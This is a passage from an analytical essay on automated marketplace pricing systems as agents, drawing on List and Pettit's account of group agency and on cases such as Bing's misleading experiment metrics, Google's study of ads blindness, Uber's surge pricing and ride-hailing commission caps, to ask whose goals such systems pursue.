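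The shocks do not prove that the tuner isn't an agent. Pettit requires an agent to be reliable only in normal circumstances, and bad lighting may mislead even his robot. Once somebody notices the fraud, the response fits both the instrument view, on which the company has fixed its tool, and the single-agent view, on which it has corrected its own mistaken belief.

The inner-agent view is more useful in the weeks before anyone notices. A forecaster who modelled the tuner separately, with its own metric and its own record of sales, would expect it to raise the reserve price because of bids from thieves, while one who treated the company as a single sensible agent would not.

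### Are the bidders part of the system?

A marketplace sells nothing without bidders, so one might count them as parts of it, as employees are parts of a company. Pettit's account of membership gives a way to compare bidders with employees. The members of a group agent acquiesce in it, meaning they play the parts it requires of them and accept the right of others to play theirs. They must do so intentionally, at least in the weak sense of foreseeing that their actions will contribute to what the group does, but they need not do so willingly. Workers who take a job to avoid starvation are still members of the company, as are its managers, directors and shareholders.

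The dealer who pays $30 for a bicycle also foresees that his payment will help the company. Pettit presents such foresight only as a minimum for membership, since otherwise every customer would be a member. A clerk who lists the bicycles for sale acts in the company's name and follows instructions that come, directly or indirectly, from whoever speaks for the company. Nobody at the company tells the dealer what to bid. He keeps to the auction's rules as anyone keeps to the terms of a purchase. Within those rules he is free to hide how much he values the bicycles to get a lower reserve, whereas a clerk who tried to lower the company's revenue would be failing at his job.

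Instacart's shoppers supplied the results of its price tests without being told that they were doing so. Pettit contrasts human groups with ant colonies and beehives, whose members contribute more or less mechanically, and he doubts that people could form a group agent through a mechanism they were unaware of. So supplying data unknowingly does not make a shopper a member of a group agent. The insects' behaviour also keeps the colony going when nesting sites or food sources change, whereas the bicycle company's bidders leave when a rival site opens.

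Ride-hailing drivers are harder to classify. A driver resembles an employee in that she follows the app's instructions about whom to collect and where to take them, and knows that each trip earns money for the platform. But the software that sets her pay has to account for the possibility that she will refuse an offer, much as it does for riders. She may therefore belong inside the boundary when we ask how the company delivers a ride, but outside it when we ask how the company sets pay. How the law classifies drivers is a separate question.

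### Taking people out of the loop

Suppose five analysts set the bicycle reserve every Monday by a written procedure. They estimate what each possible reserve would earn, vote, and check the result against their earlier decisions. This committee could meet List's conditions and be a small group agent within the company. Now suppose the company replaces all five analysts, one at a time, with programs that do the same work.

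On List's account, biological, electronic and social systems can all be agents, so replacing the committee with software need not change the verdict on agency. If the committee's estimates, goal and choices were enough to make it an agent, software with the same ones should be an agent too. List borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who uses it for procedures, such as voting, that people carry out much as a computer runs a program. A fixed auction is social software in this sense, and automating it would not make it an agent.

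Replacing the analysts with software does change how the agent is related to people. Analysts make up the committee, so its views and actions depend on theirs. The designers and operators of an AI system only cause it to exist and run, and once running it may need little human input. List compares them to parents, who help shape the person their child becomes but are not the same agent as that adult. The more completely software replaces the analysts, the harder it becomes to say that the tuner's decisions are really the staff's.

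The comparison with parents overstates a tuner's independence, because a company can change the tuner's metric or switch it off at any time, and parents can do neither to an adult child. List also limits the comparison to systems above some threshold of autonomy. He excludes systems such as a robotic floor cleaner, which can do little, and an automated train in a tunnel, which works in a restricted environment. He is concerned with systems that make high-stakes decisions or operate in largely uncontrolled surroundings, such as financial trading systems. A tuner can adjust only a few things, like the train, but it also handles a lot of money and deals with strangers who adapt to what it does, like a trading system.

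Whether an automated tuner remains part of the company depends more on whether the company's leaders choose the metric and watch the results than on who does the weekly work. If nobody looked at the results for a year, the company would have arm's-length control in name only.

Some philosophers doubt that even companies are agents. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) asks whether group agency is just a fiction. In another paper, Moen disputes that treating groups as agents helps to predict and explain their behaviour, and argues that List and Pettit do not fully appreciate how members act strategically towards one another. List responds to such doubts by arguing that the social sciences can't do without the idea of group agency. He says economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and if an explanation needs group agents, we have a provisional reason to think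 they exist.

Google's internal emails about missing revenue targets suggest how strategic behaviour might matter. A team under pressure to meet its target might push through a price rise that harmed the company in the long run, and the team's incentives would then explain the rise better than the company's goal. This objection applies more to the committee of analysts than to the programs that replace it, because programs that carry out a fixed procedure do not bargain or trade votes. But people still choose the metric, and a manager may choose one that makes her own department look good.

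## Whose goal does a tuned marketplace pursue when interests diverge?

If a manager picks a metric that makes her own department look good, she gives the tuner a goal that her colleagues may not share. People who disagree about whose goal the tuner is pursuing may all be right, because "whose" has three meanings.

### Three meanings of "whose"

Suppose a man pays a taxi driver to take a birthday cake to his sister. The man set the goal, the goal explains the driver's route, and the sister gets the cake. All three people have some claim to the goal, and nobody needs to choose among them while the trip goes well. Now suppose the sister has moved and the man wrote down her old address. The driver takes the cake there, and a stranger gets it. The address predicts the driver's route better than the man's wish to please his sister does.

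The same is true of a marketplace. If a new ranking helps shoppers find what they want, revenue rises, sellers sell more and the manager gets her bonus. An observer who assumes the tuner has any one of these aims will predict the same ranking. The predictions differ only when the aims conflict, as when improving a metric doesn't give the company what it wants, or when the company gains at its participants' expense. Managers' aims can also conflict with owners' aims, and the company's aims with the law.

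### A bug that looked like a success

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once ran an experiment in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People who had not found what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more advertisements, which looked more useful next to bad results.

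Bing's president and senior executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to increase these measures. Kohavi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, remark that if short-term experiments were a sound guide to those goals, the company should deliberately make its search results worse.

They traced the problem by splitting the number of queries in a month into three factors:

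queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The table uses invented figures to show how a fault like Bing's could work.

| Search results | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Poor, at first | 10 | 2.2 | 22.0 |
| Poor, after users start going elsewhere | 8 | 2.2 | 17.6 |

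A short experiment captures only the first two rows. Queries per session may rise because people are struggling or fall because they have given up, so neither change is clearly good. More sessions per user is a better sign, because satisfied people come back. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments.

The executives set the original goals by choosing the numbers. A tuner that launched whatever raised those numbers would have done so at the expense of the search engine, and only the goal of raising them would have explained its behaviour. The company's staff changed the criterion when the numbers no longer matched what they stood for, so that underlying goal explains the company's behaviour.

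People made that correction, and such work is slow. Kohavi and colleagues describe five puzzling experiments, including this one, each of which took several people weeks or months to analyse. The bug affected only users in the experiment, so the delay did limited harm. A similar fault in a setting the company had already launched would have affected all users until somebody understood it.

Software can give some warning. Kohavi's later textbook, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a Bing alert that goes off when an experiment raises revenue by a suspicious amount, which usually points to a serious fault such as double billing. It went off a few hours into a test of a new layout for advertisement titles, but this time the gain was genuine. Revenue rose by 12 per cent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significant harm to the main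 measures of user experience. The alert detected an unusual result, but people had to find out whether it was good. Such an alert would presumably miss a change that earned an extra 1 per cent by annoying users a little.

### Ads that teach people not to look

The textbook's first chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*, warns that a search engine scored on revenue alone might fill its pages with advertisements. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied a hidden harm of doing so, which they call ads blindness. People who see many poor advertisements gradually become less willing to click on any, and this willingness approaches a new level roughly exponentially.

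Suppose a page with two advertisements draws 10 clicks per 100 searches, and adding a third raises that to 12. Users who keep seeing three advertisements eventually click a quarter less often, and half of that drop happens in the first 30 days.

| Time since the change | Fall in willingness to click | Clicks with three ads | Clicks with two ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 14 days | 7% | 11.2 | 10.0 |
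| 48 days | 17% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 90 days | 22% | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| Eventually | 25% | 9.0 | 10.0 |

A two-week A/B test would favour the third advertisement, even though it loses clicks in the long run. Running the test for longer isn't enough, because the learned effect is small and other changes, such as a new season or a system update, can hide it.

Hohnhold and colleagues solved this by showing both groups the same page again after the test. In the example, everyone would go back to two advertisements. If the people who had seen three still clicked less often, they must have learned to do so during the earlier months. This method gives results only after the test ends, so the researchers added another comparison. Each day they picked a new set of users who normally saw the old page and showed them the new one for that day only. These users and the long-term group saw the same page, so any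 difference in clicking came from their past experience.

The results led Google to change its auction in 2011 to rank advertisements partly by how showing them would affect users' later behaviour. Google also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the conference paper their article summarises, makes a more cautious prediction for the internet at large, that showing fewer advertisements will have a neutral or even positive effect on business.

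Google's staff corrected the loop, as Bing's did, but without an obvious accident to alert them. They had to suspect that the ordinary tests were missing something, then run studies lasting about three months each. They used the results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures, and made its predictions part of how Google judges new experiments. After that, the tuner itself could reject some changes that would once have looked profitable.

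The correction protected users because annoying them cost Google money, but it did much less for advertisers. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that an experiment that randomly assigns users can't measure how a change affects advertisers or how they react. If one of Google's pricing settings makes an advertiser pay more and the advertiser stays, such a test does not reveal a problem.

### Who gains from surge pricing?

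Economists have measured conflicts between a company and its participants most closely in ride-hailing. Surge pricing raises fares at times and places where drivers are scarce. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) compares it with uniform pricing, where fares depend only on a trip's distance and duration.

Castillo described the method in his 2020 draft of the same paper. He used records of about half a million Uber trips in Houston in March and April 2017, when Uber was the only ride-hailing company there. To estimate how riders respond to price, he relied on the way Uber's algorithm rounds surge multipliers. If it rounds to the nearest tenth, for example, two riders in nearly identical conditions, with multipliers of 1.24 and 1.26, will see prices 1.2 and 1.3 times the normal fare. Any difference in how often such riders request trips is probably due to the price. He put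 such estimates into a model in which riders decide whether to request a trip, drivers decide when and where to work, and a matching system pairs them. He then ran the model again with uniform prices.

The table gives the estimated effect of surge pricing as a share of what riders pay. The riders' gain is the value they get from trips beyond the fare, and the drivers' gain is defined similarly.

| Group | Published estimate | On a $20 fare | 2020 draft |
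|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | +3.57% | +71 cents | +5.25% |
| Drivers | −0.98% | −20 cents | −1.81% |
| Uber's current profit | −0.50% | −10 cents | −1.77% |
| Total | +2.15% | +43 cents | +1.59% |

The totals differ slightly from the sum of the rows, in the draft because of sales tax. The effects changed a good deal in size between the two versions but not in direction, so the finding that riders gained and drivers lost is more reliable than any of the percentages.

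The draft explains why Uber might need surge pricing to keep its average fare low. If the price is too low for the number of riders, the few free drivers have to travel far to each pickup, which makes drivers even scarcer just when they are most needed. A uniform price has to be high all day to prevent this, while surge pricing raises the price only when necessary. Riders benefit from lower average fares and faster pickups. Drivers waste less time, but they lose more from the lower fares than they gain from the time saved. If the average fare had stayed the same, surge pricing would have helped drivers and Uber slightly.

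The drivers' loss therefore depends on what Uber would do if it could not use surge pricing. Castillo assumed that it would choose the uniform price that was best for riders, because Uber's actual price level in Houston was exactly the one that benefited riders most and far below the one that would have earned Uber the most in the short run. He got similar results when he assumed instead that Uber gave some weight to drivers and profits.

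Judging by its behaviour and by who gained, the marketplace seemed to pursue the riders' goal. But Uber set that goal, and Castillo doubts it was Uber's final aim. He thinks Uber believed that satisfied riders would make the company more valuable later. To test whether Uber valued riders' satisfaction for itself or for later profit, someone would have to break the link between the two, as in the social network experiment, but nobody outside Uber can do that.

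Later UK evidence gives Castillo's reading some support. The drivers' audit, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, found that passengers paid more after dynamic pricing began, while Uber's share rose. This fits a company that favoured riders while building its business and later wanted a return. But the comparison is weak because the country, the year and the pricing system all differ.

Drivers' interests also conflict with one another. In Castillo's published results, surge pricing hurt drivers who worked long hours the most, especially women. UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing's Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* describes a study that found a similar pattern in two Chinese cities. Tang, a co-author of the study, reports in *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* that full-time drivers worked 2 per cent fewer hours and earned 7.8 per cent less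 a week, while part-time drivers worked 17 per cent more hours and earned 21.3 per cent more. By a rough calculation, full-timers earned about 6 per cent less per hour and part-timers about 4 per cent more. A platform that reported only the average driver's income would hide this difference.

The question is sharper when a platform fits prices to each customer. Kastl, Matejka and Salz studied a ride-hailing platform where drivers bid for trips and riders choose between offers with different prices and waiting times. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* identifies it as Liftago, in Prague. The riders' choices showed how much each would pay to save time. The economists estimated that if the platform used this knowledge to set personal prices, and drivers adapted, riders' surplus would fall by 2.5 per cent but total surplus would rise by 5.2 per cent,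 because drivers and the platform together would gain more than riders lost.

### When the designer keeps the surplus

Viljoen and colleagues argue that we should expect this kind of outcome when a platform designs the market. Mechanism design owes much of its good reputation to a different situation. They quote a lecture in which Maskin describes a government that wants to provide public goods but doesn't know how much its citizens value them. The government needs rules that give citizens a reason to reveal what they want, and those rules are meant to serve the citizens' interests.

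A platform, by contrast, records what people do, so it can often estimate what they would pay without relying on them to bid honestly. It also keeps part of the money. Viljoen and colleagues trace its methods to an experimental tradition in economics that tries different rules and keeps whichever work, without needing to know why people respond as they do. Some platforms accept lower revenue for a while to get better data about their users. The operator then treats participants' choices as something to adjust rather than respect.

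They apply this argument to ride-hailing as well. Companies like Uber call their drivers independent contractors, which is hard to reconcile with giving them orders. With surge pricing, a company can get drivers to go where it wants without ordering them to. They cite research suggesting that the company may base the price on predicted demand to move drivers in advance.

Search advertising is another of their examples. Vickrey's work led to an auction that charges each advertiser for the clicks the others lose because it takes part. Google instead charges each advertiser the next bid below its own. The search-engine example, without its reserve price, has three advertisers who bid 90, 60 and 25 cents for positions that draw 100, 70 and 49 clicks a day.

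| Advertiser | Pays the next bid | Pays the cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $60.00 | $23.25 |
| Second | $17.50 | $5.25 |
| Third | $0 | $0 |

Without the top advertiser, the second would move up and gain 30 clicks worth 60 cents each, and the third would gain 21 clicks worth 25 cents each. These gains add up to $23.25.

The table exaggerates the difference because it assumes that everyone bids their true value in both auctions. When each advertiser pays the next-highest bid, an advertiser can gain more by bidding below its true value. By bidding 90 cents, the top advertiser gains 30 cents on each of 100 clicks, or $30. If it bid 59 cents, it would drop to second place and gain 65 cents on each of 70 clicks, or $45.50. Advertisers who see this will bid less, and Google will collect less than $77.50.

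Viljoen and colleagues note that Google's auction gives up honest bidding and the guarantee that advertisers end up in the best order for everyone. They also accept that it is easier to explain and improved on earlier auctions, in which advertisers wasted money on bidding software. They add that Facebook uses an auction that charges each advertiser for the value other advertisers lose because of its bid. This weakens the Google example, because a company that wants profit can also choose the format theorists prefer. The choice of format alone therefore doesn't show whom a marketplace serves. The settings the operator controls within the format, such as reserve prices and quality scores, can matter more.

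### Why a platform can't take everything

The main reply to this critique is that a platform has nothing to sell if people leave. If drivers go, riders wait longer, some riders give up, and the remaining drivers get fewer trips. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, mention that TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, lost many of its workers after it replaced its auctions with fixed hourly rates. They also mention a car-rental platform that took over price-setting from car owners. This raised the owners' revenue considerably, but more of them left.

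Their own study looks at a change that worked. In February 2024 the ride-hailing company Lyft promised drivers at least 70 per cent of what riders paid each week, after outside fees such as taxes, and began to show them how it divided each fare. If a driver's riders paid $1,000 after fees in a week and she earned $660 from those trips, Lyft would add $40. It could still keep more than 30 per cent of any single fare.

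Lyft introduced the policy in some large markets three months before the rest of the country, so Li and colleagues could compare drivers in Los Angeles with drivers in two neighbouring markets, using records of about 47 million rides. The policy raised the time drivers spent on Lyft by between 8.6 and 33.3 per cent, depending on the estimation method. Drivers earned more per hour, and riders opened the app more often and completed more of the trips they requested. Li and colleagues conclude that drivers gained without harming riders or reducing Lyft's earnings.

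If so, a company pursuing its own goal made its participants better off, and the critique can't be right about every change a platform makes. Lyft supplied the data but did not pay for the research. The estimates range widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A preliminary result also suggests that drivers who used several apps responded most, so some of Lyft's extra hours may have come from competitors. Part of Lyft's gain would then be a rival's loss, and the gain might shrink if the rival made the same promise.

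Competition for drivers is strong in ride-hailing because switching is easy. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, notes that drivers typically work for more than one platform and that riders can change apps with little effort, which limits how much either company can take.

The reply is much weaker where people have few alternatives. Hall reviews studies of taxes on ride-hailing, which riders mostly end up paying. In neighbourhoods with poor public transport and few cars, riders hardly cut back when prices rise, and one study found that minority neighbourhoods bore a disproportionate share of the tax for this reason. A platform that set fares by area could raise them most in the same places. Google's advertisers, who divided their budgets largely by market share, were in a similar position.

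People also need to notice that they are losing, which Google's advertisers could hardly do. In December 2024, Uber began showing its UK drivers the average share it kept each week, but not the share it kept from each trip, so drivers still can't easily tell which trips pay badly.

Even in a competitive market, a platform only has to keep enough people on each side, and they need not be the same people. Tang says that part-time drivers' extra work made up for the hours that full-timers cut. The platform kept its supply of drivers while the people who relied on it most earned less. The argument from competition applies to the two sides of the market as groups, and much less to particular members of them.

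### Targets for the quarter

Conflicts inside a company are harder to observe. Owners usually want the company to be valuable for years, while managers may have bonuses that depend on this quarter's results. In the earlier bicycle example with bidders who get discouraged, a $50 reserve earns more per sale at first than a $30 reserve but drives bidders away sooner.

| Reserve while both bidders remain | Expected revenue, next 5 sales | Expected revenue, next 20 sales |
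|---|---|---|
| $50 | $193 | $646 |
| $30 | $191 | $728 |

A manager whose bonus depends on the next five sales will choose a $50 reserve, while an owner who looks any further ahead will choose $30. If the manager controls the tuner's metric, her target will explain the reserve better than the owner's long-term interest. In one sense the owner set the goal by agreeing to the bonus, but the owner would regret the result.

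A quarterly target can replace the company's goal, at least in the part of the company that has to meet it, or it can merely make people work harder at the same goal. What the managers do after reaching the target is some evidence of which has happened. If they stop looking for ways to raise revenue, the target was their goal, but if they keep looking, it was probably just a deadline.

Google's record does not show which of these happened there. Its advertising team looked for auction changes to help meet revenue targets, but profitable price rises may have suited the shareholders as well as the managers. Telling the two apart would require a change that raised revenue for the quarter but lowered it later, such as showing more advertisements than users will tolerate. Google instead cut the number of advertisements on mobile search, which suggests that it did not always put short-term revenue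 first.

### Court orders and price caps

A law can change a company's behavior without changing its goal. Hall describes proposals to cap a ride-hailing platform's commission, the difference between what the rider pays and what the driver gets. He explains that the cap should be a dollar amount per trip rather than a percentage of the fare. Suppose a platform charges $20 for a ride, pays the driver $15 and sells 100 rides. It considers raising the fare to $22, which would lose five of those rides.

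| Rule | Commission at $20 | Commission at $22 | Best fare for the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $500 | $665 | $22 |
| At most 25% of the fare | $500 | $522.50 | $22 |
| At most $5 a ride | $500 | $475 | $20 |

In the first row the platform keeps the whole increase, and under the percentage cap it keeps a quarter of it. Under the dollar cap it can earn more only by selling more rides, so it doesn't change the fare. The goal of maximizing total commission explains all three results. If a city repealed the dollar cap, the platform would raise the fare the next day.

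How a company behaves after a rule ends is a good test of whether the rule changed its goal. The judgment that requires Google to report some auction changes lasts six years. If Google goes back to unannounced price increases as soon as it can, the judgment only limited how it pursued revenue. If it keeps telling advertisers about increases when it no longer has to, the judgment may have changed its goal, though Google might also have found that openness is profitable. The same test applies to Instacart's decision to end item price tests after a public outcry.

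The tuner and the company can have different goals. If the bicycle company's staff subtract its fines from the revenue that the tuner compares, the tuner's goal, in the sense that explains behaviour, becomes revenue after fines. The company still wants what it wanted before, and would stop subtracting the fines if the law were repealed.

### A goal that only Congress can change

The US government's spectrum auctions work differently, because Congress wrote their goals into a statute. FCC officials can change the format between sales, but they can't drop a goal just because a sale raised little money. Only Congress can do that, by passing a law that anyone can read.

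A statute is better evidence of who set an auction's goal than of who benefits from it. Viljoen and colleagues report a claim by the historians of economics Mirowski and Nik-Khah that telecommunications companies lobbied behind the scenes for designs of the 1994 spectrum auction that favoured them, although the official story credited the elegance of game theory. If Mirowski and Nik-Khah are right, the bidders influenced the rules before the sale, while the stated goals remained the public's.

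In a tuned marketplace, the participants may not know that the goal has changed. When Bing gave more weight to how often people came back, it changed what its experiments would favour, and advertisers and users could not have told from the page. That change was probably good for users. But the company could have switched to a worse metric just as quietly, without being slowed by a duty like the FCC's to allow public comment.
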